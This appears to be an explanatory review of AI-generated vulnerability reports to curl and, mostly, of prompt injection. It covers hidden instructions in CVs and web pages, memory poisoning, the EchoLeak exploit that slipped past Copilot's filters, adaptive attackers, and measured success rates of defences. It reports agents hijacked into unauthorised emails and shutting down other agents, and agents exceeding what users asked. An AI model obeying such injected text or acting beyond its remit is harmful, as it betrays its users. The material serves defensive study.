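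Curl was not typical. According to figures from HackerOne, which ran the reward programme, reports to comparable projects such as Ruby and Node had stayed roughly flat or declined. Curl also had no such trouble with pull requests, in which outsiders propose changes to its code. Stenberg thinks this is because about 200 automated jobs test each proposal, and no one needs to look at it until it passes.

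### What a computer can and cannot reject

Maintainers have to read and understand a vulnerability report written only in prose before they can reject it. When a report includes a reproducer, a script or program that triggers the claimed flaw, the curl maintainers run it on the current version of curl in an isolated environment. If the claimed crash does not happen, they can set the report aside without following its argument. If it does, they can turn the reproducer into a test for the fix.

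Stenberg now wants a reproducer with every report. Writing one used to be among the hardest parts of a reporter's job, but in the posts collected with *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg says "now it's just a prompt or two". In September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a serious flaw, found with the company's OSS-Scanner service, that could in rare conditions let a malicious server run its own code on the victim's machine. Her report included a complete environment for reproducing it, and the curl team confirmed the flaw within hours.

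A reproducer proves that the software behaves in a certain way, but whether this is a vulnerability depends on what its developers intended. In May 2026, the curl project received a report of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities from a user who had scanned its code with Claude Mythos. After some hours' work, the team accepted one, of low severity. As Stenberg explains in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, another was an ordinary bug and the other three were limitations that curl's documentation already mentions. A reproducer could have demonstrated those limitations, but they would still not have been vulnerabilities.

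Some claims about the past are also easier to check than others. If a flaw has a reproducer, the maintainers can run it on older versions to find out when the flaw appeared. But nobody can rerun a past intrusion. An investigator has only the records that remain, and a language model that summarises them may add a step that never took place.

A program can catch some such inventions by requiring the model to cite a log entry for each event, then checking that the entry exists and that exact details, such as times and addresses, match it. It can't establish that the attacker was looking for customer records, or that a missing entry means nothing happened. As with other sources, the model may also cite a real entry and draw the wrong conclusion from it.

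*HalluWorld* (2026) offers indirect evidence about investigations. It places a model in a small world, such as a grid, a chess game or a computer terminal, whose true state the testers know, and asks the model about what it has seen. The strongest of about a dozen models made almost no mistakes about what was directly in front of them, but still made mistakes when recalling earlier observations and predicting the effects of actions. The models also consistently accepted statements from the environment over their own observations. The tests don't measure how often a model invents findings in a real investigation, but an investigation lasting hours depends heavily on memory, and an intruder may have left misleading text for the investigator to read.

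### Better reports, and more of them

AI tools were finding real flaws even while many false reports were arriving. In October 2025 the curl team finished working through 809 possible issues from two AI-based code analysers, ZeroPath and Aisle. About 15% were real problems, which the team fixed, according to Stenberg's newsletter of October 17, 2025. The people behind the tools worked with the maintainers, whereas many of the people seeking rewards had passed on whatever a chatbot produced.

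Ordinary reports improved in the spring of 2026. Curl had returned to HackerOne in March, without the rewards. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that slop was no longer a problem. Nearly every report showed signs of AI use, but the share confirmed as vulnerabilities was back to 15 or 16%. Other projects noticed the same improvement. Willy Tarreau, a developer quoted by Willison, said that the Linux kernel's security list had received two or three reports a week two years earlier and was now receiving five to ten a day, most of them now correct.

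Ending the rewards may explain part of what happened at curl, since it removed a reason to send in guesses. But in a poll that Stenberg acknowledges was informal, maintainers of projects as different as Firefox, Django and Wireshark reported the same trend, which suggests that better tools were the main cause.

The return to 15 or 16% understates the improvement because it leaves out ordinary bugs, which made up about 43% of curl's vulnerability reports in 2026, up from 19% in the first years of the reward programme. So the share of reports that described no real problem fell from about 65% to roughly 40%.

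In November 2026 Anthropic's OSS-Scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once, many with reproducers. The curl team initially judged that five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity, 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. Following the advice in the remaining report would have introduced the vulnerability it described. By that count, 41 of the 45 reports (91%) identified real bugs or vulnerabilities, but only 11% were vulnerabilities. The 11% is not directly comparable with earlier figures because the project had by then raised its requirements for the lowest severity level.

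These results come from a single, unusually well-tested project. They suggest that hallucination in the narrow sense, such as citing a function that does not exist, is now a small part of the problem there, but that people still have to judge which real flaws matter. Stenberg considers a high volume of good reports "much harder" to deal with than slop, because the maintainers feel obliged to fix real flaws. By May 2026 curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the 2025 rate. In July the maintainers refused all vulnerability reports for a month to rest, and since 26 October they have asked reporters to post less serious flaws in public, where others can help assess them.

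## Why a language model can take text it reads as an order

In an example from David C, a recruiter uses a program that asks a language model to score each CV against a job's requirements. One candidate has hidden a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview.

The candidate can hide the line from people by printing it in white on a white page. Before the CV reaches the model, another program extracts the text and usually discards its colour and size, so the model receives the hidden line in the same form as the rest. The application then joins the developer's instruction and the CV into one prompt. Developers have trained the model to carry out requests, so a request in the CV makes a compliant answer more likely. If the model outputs "approve", ordinary code adds the candidate to the interview list. Each program has worked as intended, and the recruiter sees only a favourable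 recommendation.

Many current models would ignore such a crude trick, but whether they do depends on their training. In older kinds of software, a fixed rule can determine whether the program treats text as an order.

### How programmers cured SQL injection

Programs use the language SQL to give commands to databases. A website might look up customers by pasting whatever name a visitor types between two single quotation marks in an SQL command. The name O'Brien would break the search, because the database would read the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark and "Brien" as part of the command. An attacker can type an apostrophe followed by SQL that makes the database reveal or change its contents.

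A parameterised query prevents this. The program first sends the database a command with an empty slot for the name. The database works out the structure of the command, such as which table to search, before it receives the name. It then treats the name only as a value to compare with the stored names, so no name can change the command, and the programmer doesn't have to guess what attackers might type.

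The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when Willison published his first post on the subject on 12 September. Four days later, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. He quoted a programmer known as glyph, who explained that the fixes for earlier injection attacks correct syntax errors, while instructions to a language model have no formal syntax to correct. That week, a Twitter user had used a message in plain English to make a bot promoting remote work accuse a US senator of being the Zodiac Killer.

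The Twitter user addressed the bot directly. An early paper on indirect injection, the kind in the CV example, followed in 2023.

Willison hoped that the companies behind the models would provide separate channels for instructions and input, and he wanted formal research proving that this worked.

### Labels that a model can disregard

Developers have since added something like those channels, using special markers to divide a chat model's context into roles such as the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the model's own reasoning and tool output. A well-built application prevents outsiders from inserting these markers, so it can label a CV as tool output before the model reads it.

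This resembles a parameterised query, but the markers have a much weaker effect. A database's code has no way to execute what is in the slot. In a language model, the markers are tokens in the same sequence as everything else, and they influence the output only to the extent that the model has been trained to respond to them.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how far that is. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which changes as the token passes through the model's layers. Ye and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify a token's role from these numbers. They used ordinary web text and wrapped the same passages in each of five role labels, so the probe could learn to distinguish roles only by the labels' effect on the numbers.

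They then took 200 real conversations and relabelled the users' messages as tool output. Across four models, the probe still gave an average probability of 76–88% that these messages came from the user, and at most 20% that they came from a tool. If the label determined how a model represented text, the probe should have classified them as tool output. In a separate test on one conversation, the model's reasoning registered as reasoning almost as strongly without any labels (83%) as with the correct ones (85%). The models seem to use the same internal signal for text that is labelled as a user's and text that only sounds like a user's.

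This signal also predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues tried 1,000 times to get an agent to leak a file, using the same command with different text around it. When the attempts were grouped by how strongly the command registered as the user's, 2% succeeded in the lowest group and 70% in the highest.

The four models had 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models may represent roles better. A model can also mistake the source of a command and still refuse it. In another of the paper's experiments, plain injected commands to leak a file succeeded at most 2% of the time against every model but one. Ye and colleagues think models refuse such commands because they have memorised what common attacks look like. If so, they are less protected against a request that looks ordinary, such as one to approve a CV.

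### The argument that models are inherently confusable

David C recommends treating prompt injection as a confused deputy problem instead of as another form of SQL injection. A confused deputy is a privileged program that is tricked by someone without its privileges into acting for them. The screening system is allowed to add names to the interview list and the candidate is not, so the candidate gets the system to do it.

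Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy. For example, a backup program may have permission to write to any file, and a user may ask it to save a copy over somebody else's work. The programmer can prevent this by making the program check each request against the user's rights. A language model can't reliably make such a check, because it can't reliably tell who is making the request. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" and advises organisations to limit the likelihood and impact of attacks. He adds that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

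He writes at one point that the risk "can't be mitigated", but elsewhere only that there is "a good chance" it never will be properly mitigated. His argument supports only the weaker claim. Current models have no built-in boundary between instructions and data, which makes a complete cure hard to find but does not rule one out.

Two weeks later, OpenAI conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved. It compared the problem to scams and social engineering, which suggests a different reason for pessimism. People can tell a stranger's letter from an employer's order, and they still fall for fraud. If the comparison is right, a model that perfectly separated instructions from data could still be deceived. Google's security staff take a similar view. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that prompt injection isn't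 the kind of technical problem "you 'solve' and move on".

### What an impossibility theorem assumes

Computer memory had no built-in boundary between programs and data either, and for decades attackers exploited this by supplying data that the machine then ran as a program. Engineers responded with several protections, including hardware that marks some areas of memory as non-executable. In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) describe this history and argue that language models also need a boundary enforced by their design. They offer a proof that without one, it is impossible to prevent prompt injection completely.

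Their proof starts from how well anyone could tell, from a model's internal numbers, whether a piece of text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

P = ½(1 − TV)

where TV measures how different the two kinds of text look inside the model. It is 1 if their representations never overlap and 0 if they are distributed identically. With a TV of 0.98, even the best possible judge would be wrong 1% of the time. Pant and colleagues add that untrusted text feeds into the same computation that decides on actions, and that a finite amount of training cannot cover the endless ways of rewording an input.

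The overlap is easy to prove at the model's first step, where the word "the" has the same representation in an order and in a CV. Deeper in the model, a word's representation also depends on its context, including any role labels. Pant and colleagues assume without proof that the two kinds of text still overlap there, but much of the dispute is about whether training could separate them.

The theorem also uses a very strict standard. If two pieces of untrusted text have the same meaning, the model must give exactly the same probability to each decision about an action, such as whether to call a tool. A model would fail if rewording an email raised the probability of a wrong action from one in a million to two in a million, but a model that obeyed every injected order, however worded, could pass. The theorem is therefore little evidence of how often attacks succeed.

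The theorem does not apply to systems that process trusted and untrusted text in separate components, keep untrusted text from influencing certain computations, or let code outside the model decide which actions to take.

### Building the boundary into the model

Researchers have begun to build models that process instructions and data differently. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) introduced a way to measure how well a model separates the two and found that none of nine models had a dedicated mechanism for doing so. Rewording the prompt or training the models further either failed to separate them reliably or made the models much less useful.

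In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) changed the first step, in which a model looks up a list of numbers for each token. If the token belongs to data, their method takes the numbers in pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The word "approve" therefore has one representation in the developer's instruction and another in the CV. The application's code determines which text to rotate, and nothing in the CV can change that. The researchers then trained the altered models on about 52,000 ordinary examples of instructions and answers, none of which contained an attack.

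The test for separation placed an unrelated instruction sometimes among the instructions and sometimes in the data. A model scores well if it carries out the instruction in the first case but not in the second. Models with the rotation scored between 12 and 44 percentage points higher than models with only written markers. On one set of indirect injections, the average attack success rate, here the share of test cases in which the model followed the injection, fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. On another set, it fell only from 45% to 36%, and it rose for one of the six models.

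The rotation itself seems to have made the difference. When Zverev and colleagues left an injected instruction's numbers unrotated, the same model carried it out almost twice as often. But their models were small, each test was a single exchange, and nobody had revised the attacks to beat this defence.

*Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the attention mechanism. To choose the next token, a model combines information from the earlier ones. Each layer has dozens of components called attention heads, and each head weights the earlier tokens differently. The method multiplies the weights on untrusted text by a learned factor between 0 and 1, then rescales all the weights to add up to one. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between the recruiter's instruction and the hidden line in the CV. With a factor of 0.1 for the CV and 1 for the instruction,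 the instruction gets 91% of the weight and the hidden line 9%. Each head has its own factors, so some can give the CV almost no weight while others still process it, and the model can still summarise the candidate's experience.

Shilov and colleagues tested this with adaptive attacks, in which a second model learned by trial and error to write injections that worked. The table gives the share of attack goals that the most successful attacker achieved, counting only goals that were not used to train it. The SecAlign defence trains a model to ignore injected instructions without changing the model's design.

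| Model | No added defence | SecAlign | Heads of Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

The improvement is large, but a better attacker might succeed more often. The most successful attackers against the new design were trained against models defended by SecAlign. An attacker trained directly against the new design on GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in only about 3% of its training attempts, which gave it little to learn from. Someone with the model's weights can also use a stronger method, which calculates how to change the text. That method still reached a 50% success rate, and although it needed about three times as much computing power as against the undefended model, that increase will not stop a determined attacker.

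Separating instructions from data can also make a model less useful. When Shilov and colleagues adapted the rotation method to GPT-OSS-20B, the model could hardly use tools and completed at most about 10% of its tasks. Three of the researchers had also worked on the rotation method, so the test was probably not biased against it. Shilov and colleagues' own design preserved performance on most tests, but it cut Llama's completion rate on one set of agent tasks from 34% to 18%.

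A model that ignores injected text may also fail to report it, and a recruiter, for example, would presumably want to know which candidates had tried to cheat this way. In a test on emails, GPT-OSS-20B flagged 11% of injections without the new design and 3% with it.

These experiments show that a model can be much harder to hijack when its design keeps track of where text came from, which counts against the claim that nobody can add a boundary. But the boundary is still partly learned, unlike the one in a parameterised query, and none of these designs guarantees that an injection will fail.

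### False claims and legitimate instructions

The hidden line in the CV could be a claim that the hiring manager has already approved the candidate, rather than an order. A model that treats the whole CV as data might still act as if that were true.

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. An agent that ignores all such claims will refuse genuine refunds, while one that accepts them will pay out on false claims. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without blocking some legitimate requests.

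Researchers wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause, which either claimed authority the user had not granted or made a neutral request. Two widely available prompt-injection detectors could barely tell the versions apart, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. But the detectors were given only the emails, which did not show what the user had authorised.

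False authority made only a small difference to the agent. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama-3.3-70B wrongly replied to 54% of the emails claiming authority and 50% of the neutral ones. Its main failing was doing more than the user had asked. An automated attacker that could revise the context of its requests had a much larger effect, raising the attack success rate against an email assistant from under 1% to 96.7%.

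Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument applies to an agent that cannot check what it reads. If the agent can look up the approval in the company's records, it does not have to rely on the email. The argument would apply equally to a human clerk without access to those records, which fits OpenAI's comparison with scams.

Some outside text is also supposed to direct the agent. Shilov and colleagues point out that a user who asks an agent to install a program may want it to follow the instructions that come with the program. Even text that the agent treats only as data can affect its actions, for example when it sends an invitation to the address given in a CV. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls separating instructions from data a key research problem. It says that separation, "if attainable", could stop a large class of attacks but is unlikely to be enough alone.

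### Injected text in an agent's memory

Many agents keep notes between conversations, such as a user's preferences or a company's procedures. The application stores these notes, usually in a file or database, and copies entries into the model's context when they seem relevant. If an injection gets into the notes, it can affect conversations long after the agent read the page or email it came from.

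Forcepoint demonstrated this with a travel assistant, according to ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* (2026). The assistant visited a web page containing text invisible to people and stored that text as a useful fact. When the user later asked for travel advice, the assistant recommended the attacker's fake booking service. This demonstration by a security vendor shows that the attack is possible, but not that it is common.

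Memory also complicates designs that separate instructions from data. The web page arrives labelled as untrusted, but the agent writes the note itself, and Heads of Security, for example, normally treats the model's own output as trusted. Unless the application records where a note came from and restores the untrusted label, the agent will later treat the attacker's claim as its own.

Forcepoint recommends scoring each entry for risk before storing it, then rejecting suspicious entries or asking the user to confirm them. An entry that names a false but plausible supplier could still pass, for the same reason that a false approval can.

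An attacker may also be able to change what a stored note refers to. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a case that Shapira and colleagues documented, in which an outsider persuaded an agent to help write a set of rules for itself. The agent's memory contained only a link to the document, which the outsider could still edit. After the outsider added new rules, the agent tried to shut down other agents, remove people from a chat server and send unauthorised emails. The new rules did not exist when the agent first saved the link, so checking the memory file then would not have revealed them.

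### Evidence from real systems

In 2025 researchers at Aim Labs found a serious flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. An attacker could send an email that caused Copilot to leak confidential data without the victim clicking on anything. *EchoLeak* (2025), named after the flaw, describes how the attack got past a filter for prompt injections and a safeguard that removed suspicious links, then sent the data out through a Microsoft service that the security rules allowed. Aim Labs reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it before the details became public. Nobody is known to have exploited it.

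The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* (2025) reports that attackers used prompt injection to uncover the hidden instructions of Microsoft's Bing chatbot and to steal secrets through GitHub's Copilot, a programming assistant. The article describes manipulating CV screening as possible "at least in theory".

Google's scan of the public web was broader but less detailed. Google searched for phrases common in known injections, then used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, and people reviewed the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, often because they came from articles about prompt injection. Some of the real injections came from website owners trying to make AI assistants promote their business or add context to summaries. Others were meant to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never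 finished loading.

Google found only a few attempts to steal data, and they were simple. Its researchers judged that the instructions to delete files were unlikely to work. Google measured the 32% rise in malicious cases by repeating the scan on different monthly archives, so the rise probably reflects a real increase in the injections the scan could recognise. But the scan would miss unusual wording, and the archives contain few pages from social media and no private emails, which the EchoLeak attack used.

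Forcepoint's search found more worrying signs. Help Net Security reported that one page contained complete details of a PayPal payment for an agent to make, and that several websites used the same injection templates, which Forcepoint took as evidence of organised tools rather than isolated experiments. Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that by August 2026 criminals were developing indirect injection tools to use against AI agents. This is evidence of intent, but it does not show how many people such tools have harmed.

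The modest number of known attacks is only limited reassurance. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but David C says attacks peaked only around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL databases and few had adequate protection. He fears the same will happen with prompt injection as companies build language models into most of their software.

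## Training and filtering against prompt injection, and how resistance is measured

Models built to separate instructions from data are still research prototypes, and the agents people use today rely on simpler defences. An application can mark outside text, a developer can train the model to ignore instructions in that text, and a second program can screen what the agent reads or does. Published attack success rates have fallen substantially with these methods, to zero in one recent test. How much these results tell us depends on how the testers chose their attacks and how many attempts they allowed.

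### Marking outside text

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise an email. The application can put markers around the email and tell the model that everything between them is data. Spotlighting also alters the email itself, for example by putting an unusual character between the words, so that every part of the text is marked as coming from the email. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the email, so that it is the last instruction the model reads.

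These methods take little effort and work with any model, because they change only the prompt. But like role labels, they help only if the model responds to them as intended. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the attacker's text can therefore still steer the model.

### Training the model to ignore planted instructions

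In one common training method, the developer takes ordinary tasks, plants an instruction in the data for each, and supplies two answers, one that completes the user's task and one that follows the planted instruction. Training makes the first answer more likely relative to the second. SecAlign, which Shilov and colleagues compared with their own design, works this way.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task in a simulated setting, an automated check scores the attempt, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. This doesn't require prepared answers. Anthropic plants injections in simulated web pages and rewards Claude for recognising them and refusing to comply, including when the text sounds urgent or official.

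Either way, the developer needs a large supply of attacks. Google DeepMind (2025) used an automated attacker to write injections aimed at sensitive information, then trained its Gemini model to ignore them and carry on with the user's request. SecurityWeek reports results for one attack method that drafts injections, tests them and develops the promising ones. In an email scenario, it succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and, after the training, still succeeded 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5. OpenAI also trains its models against an automated attacker, called GPT-Red, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

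A badly designed reward can teach the model to stop work whenever it sees something suspicious. This blocks the attack but leaves the user's task unfinished, so anyone can disrupt the agent by putting a suspicious line where it will read it. He et al. therefore measure how often the attack succeeds, how often the agent completes the user's task during an attack, and how often it completes the task without one.

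### Screening text and actions

An input classifier checks each email, page or file for injections before the model acts on it. If it finds one, the application can discard the text or warn the model. Another kind of detector gives a model a secret word to repeat while it processes the text. If the word doesn't appear in the output, an instruction in the text has probably diverted the model.

An action classifier checks what the agent is about to do. In OpenAI's resignation example, an input classifier would have had to recognise the planted email as an attack. An action classifier given the user's request would have had to detect that an agent asked for an out-of-office reply was mistakenly about to send a letter of resignation, which is much easier.

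Anthropic's auto mode combines the two. Input classifiers, which Anthropic calls probes, flag suspicious text, and an action classifier blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. Anthropic says an attack has to defeat both layers independently. If each layer misses one attack in ten, one in a hundred gets past both when their misses are unrelated, but one in ten does when the same attacks fool both layers. An action that looks routine, such as paying a plausible invoice, may be hard for either layer to catch.

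False alarms limit how strict a classifier can be. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 emails, one of which contains an injection, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The classifier will raise about 100 false alarms for one real attack. If the agent discards every flagged email, the user loses about 100 harmless ones, and if it asks the user about each one, the user will soon stop reading the warnings.

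### Why fixed lists of attacks mislead

The easiest way to test a defence is to run a published list of attacks against it. A study by He and colleagues compared this method with adaptive attacks, using seven defences and a small model, Qwen3-4B. The tasks came from AgentDojo, a public test in which an agent works with simulated bank accounts, travel bookings, office files and chat messages.

The static attacks were fixed templates supplied with AgentDojo. The adaptive attackers could see whether each injection had worked against the defence, and they revised their injections accordingly. For each defence, He and colleagues recorded the success rate of the best static attack and of the best adaptive one. Averaged over the defences, this rate rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, it rose less, by 11.5 percentage points.

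Some of this increase may come from the choice of test cases rather than from adaptation. The static rates cover 420 cases, but adaptive attacks are resource-intensive, so He and colleagues ran them on only 40, chosen because the model was vulnerable there. A static rate of 21.7% corresponds to about 91 of the 420 cases, which is more than the 40 selected. The static attacks might also have succeeded on well over 21.7% of those 40 cases.

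Selection is a less convincing explanation for the defences that did best on the fixed list. Three of them had low static rates, yet adaptive attacks succeeded against them up to 50% of the time. A defence that fails in 1% of the 420 cases fails in about four, so even if all four were among the selected 40, its static rate on those 40 would be only about 10%.

He and colleagues argue that these defences fail because they check whether text resembles known injections. The attacker can reword that text without changing its purpose. For example, a classifier trained mostly on commands may miss a request worded as a statement. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion on a larger scale in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). They broke all twelve of the defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection that they examined, although most had originally been reported to have attack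 success rates near zero.

As an alternative, He and colleagues propose training the model to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request, which the attacker cannot rewrite. Six kinds of adaptive attack succeeded on average 2.92% of the time against one model with this defence and 3.75% against the other, and no attack reached 10%. These results are good, but they come from the defence's own designers and from small models. The method should work less well when the harmful action fits the request. If a user asks an agent to process travel refunds, paying a refund serves the request even when the email asking for it lies about who approved it.

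### More attacks do not always make better training

Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that researchers at the same three universities later examined how the choice of training attacks affects a defence. They ran two automated attack tools against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each tool's working attacks and tested both copies with three new attacks.

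The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. The most successful new attack hijacked it in 47.5% of cases, compared with 27.5% for the other copy. The test again used only 40 cases known to be vulnerable, so these rates represent 19 and 11 hijacked tasks, and chance could explain some of the difference. But the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups tested.

They attribute the difference at least partly to repetition. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, it tends to reuse that trick across tasks in slightly different words. Both tools include checks meant to encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording, which a tool can produce by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of versions of the same trick may learn to resist little besides that trick.

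This experiment shows that the number of successful attacks in a training set is a poor measure of the protection it provides. It doesn't show that training on attacks makes an agent weaker than no training, because it compares two trained models. The tools that supplied the models' attacks also differed in more than the number they found. Anthropic uses both human security researchers and automated systems to find attacks, and says the humans consistently find more creative ones.

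The researchers' system, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attack tool an extra reward for finding a new one. Attackers who rewrote their injections about 250 times still succeeded in up to 10% of the 40 cases. When there was no attack, Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of its tasks after the training, slightly more than the 61.86% it completed before.

### What repeated attempts reveal

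If one attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The term in brackets is the chance that one attempt fails, and raising it to the power k gives the chance that all k attempts fail. With p at 1% and k at 100, the formula gives the 63% mentioned earlier. Published results let us check whether attempts really are independent.

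AI developers widely use two tests from the security company Gray Swan. For the older one, thousands of expert testers refined attacks against leading models, and Gray Swan kept those that worked against several. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the results for Anthropic's leading model of late 2025. A single attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, at least one of ten attempts succeeded in 33.6% of cases, and at least one of a hundred succeeded in 63%. Some competing models had rates as high as 92%.

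The newer test was developed from a public competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff from Gray Swan, several AI companies, and government institutes in Britain and the United States. The test has 28 scenarios in which an injection tries to cause serious harm, such as stealing private data or making a payment. Anthropic used 1,130 attacks chosen because they worked against several models.

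The table compares the measured rates with what the formula predicts.

| Gray Swan test | Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Older | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Newer | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Newer | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |
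| Newer | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |

The formula overestimates the risk in every row, and for Opus 4.5 the gap grows with the number of attempts. This is probably because the scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose Opus 4.5 resisted every attack in 37% of scenarios and failed 7.5% of attempts in the other 63%. The overall rates would then be 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for ten and 63% for a hundred, almost exactly as measured. Real scenarios don't fall into two neat groups, and other mixtures would fit too, but the example shows how further attempts can stop helping an attacker, since they add nothing in scenarios where the model resists every attack.

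Anthropic's computer-use tests, in which the agent works through the screen as a person would, show the same effect more clearly. An automated attacker made 200 attempts against Opus 5 in each of 14 scenarios, and about 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded. All the successes occurred in one scenario, whereas we would expect independent successes to be spread across about nine.

An average rate can therefore hide a serious weakness. Low rates in the other thirteen scenarios would be little help to a company whose agent worked in that one. Similarly, an average of 0.2% could mean that every attack succeeds once in 500 attempts, or that one attack in 500 works on nearly everyone. The difference matters when an attacker can send the same email to thousands of users of the same agent.

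The attempts in the Gray Swan tests also come from a fixed collection of attacks, so the results "within 15 attempts" don't account for real attackers' ability to learn from each failure. That learning could cancel some or all of the benefit from correlated attempts.

### Progress in the published figures

Opus 4.5's 33.6% within ten attempts and Opus 5's 2.0% within fifteen come from tests with different scenarios and attacks, so they can't be compared to measure a change in risk. The older test may also measure a different kind of failure. Anthropic published results for indirect injection alone and for a combined test that added direct injection and jailbreaks, and The Decoder doesn't say which set its figures come from.

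Comparisons within one test are more reliable. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic stopped reporting the older Gray Swan test because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. This progress is on a fixed set of known attacks, and may partly reflect familiarity with them.

Anthropic's coding tests come closer to an adaptive attack. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. With extended thinking, in which the model writes out its reasoning first, 7.03% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against Opus 5. The number of scenarios with at least one successful attack fell less, from 23 to 13. The attacker had practised on earlier models, so the results may somewhat overstate the newest model's resistance.

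Probes further reduced successful attacks on Opus 5 in the coding test, to 0.18% of attempts and four scenarios. They helped Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, much less. The share of attempts that succeeded fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of scenarios with a successful attack rose from eight to eleven. Probes are unlikely to have made the model more vulnerable, because with so few successes, chance can easily move the results in either direction.

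Other companies' models did worse than Claude on the newer Gray Swan test. The best of them, Meta's Muse Spark, failed within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed 20.0% of the time, only slightly less than its predecessor GPT-5.5 (20.8%). The less capable GPT-5.6 variants, Terra and Luna, failed 30.4% and 43.9% of the time. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards, whereas the others may have had some, so this difference did not favour Claude.

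OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, was considerably more resistant than Sol. On a larger Gray Swan collection of 1,810 attacks, OpenAI reports an attack success rate within 15 attempts of 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. Sol's rate on Anthropic's smaller collection was 20.0%, which shows that the choice of attacks matters, so we can't compare Astra's 8.5% directly with Opus 5's 2.0%. Opus 5's rate was one-tenth of Sol's on the same collection, and Astra's was about one-third, which suggests that Opus 5 is more resistant. But this comparison is rough, and OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards switched on.

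OpenAI's internal score for indirect injection rose from 96.23% of attacks resisted to 99.79%. These tests use GPT-Red, and OpenAI trains Astra with the same approach, so part of the gain may come from practice against similar attacks, which makes the external test better evidence. Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override the developer's instructions, slightly more than its 99.79% for indirect injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks on the previous generation also succeeded more often when they arrived through tools and outside content.

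Not every developer has published figures like these. According to VentureBeat, Google claimed in its Gemini 3 report that the model was more resistant to prompt injection than earlier models, but the report included no absolute attack success rates for different uses and no results for repeated attempts. A customer can't tell from a relative improvement how many attacks still succeed.

### Has Opus 5 solved browser injection?

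Browser agents are especially exposed because they read pages written by strangers and can fill in forms, click buttons and follow links. In late 2025 Anthropic tested its Chrome extension with an attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each setting. Without safeguards, Opus 4.5 failed against 8.0% of the attacks it encountered. The extension's original safeguards reduced this to 7.6%, and improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. Anthropic wrote that even a 1% rate was a meaningful risk.

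For Opus 5, Anthropic used a different test with 129 browser scenarios, none of which the models had seen in training. Professional testers wrote the attacks, and the attacker had ten attempts per scenario. For models using extended thinking, the table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success.

| Model | Without safeguards | With auto mode |
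|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% (11 scenarios) | 0% (none) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% (81 scenarios) | 0.08% (1 scenario) |
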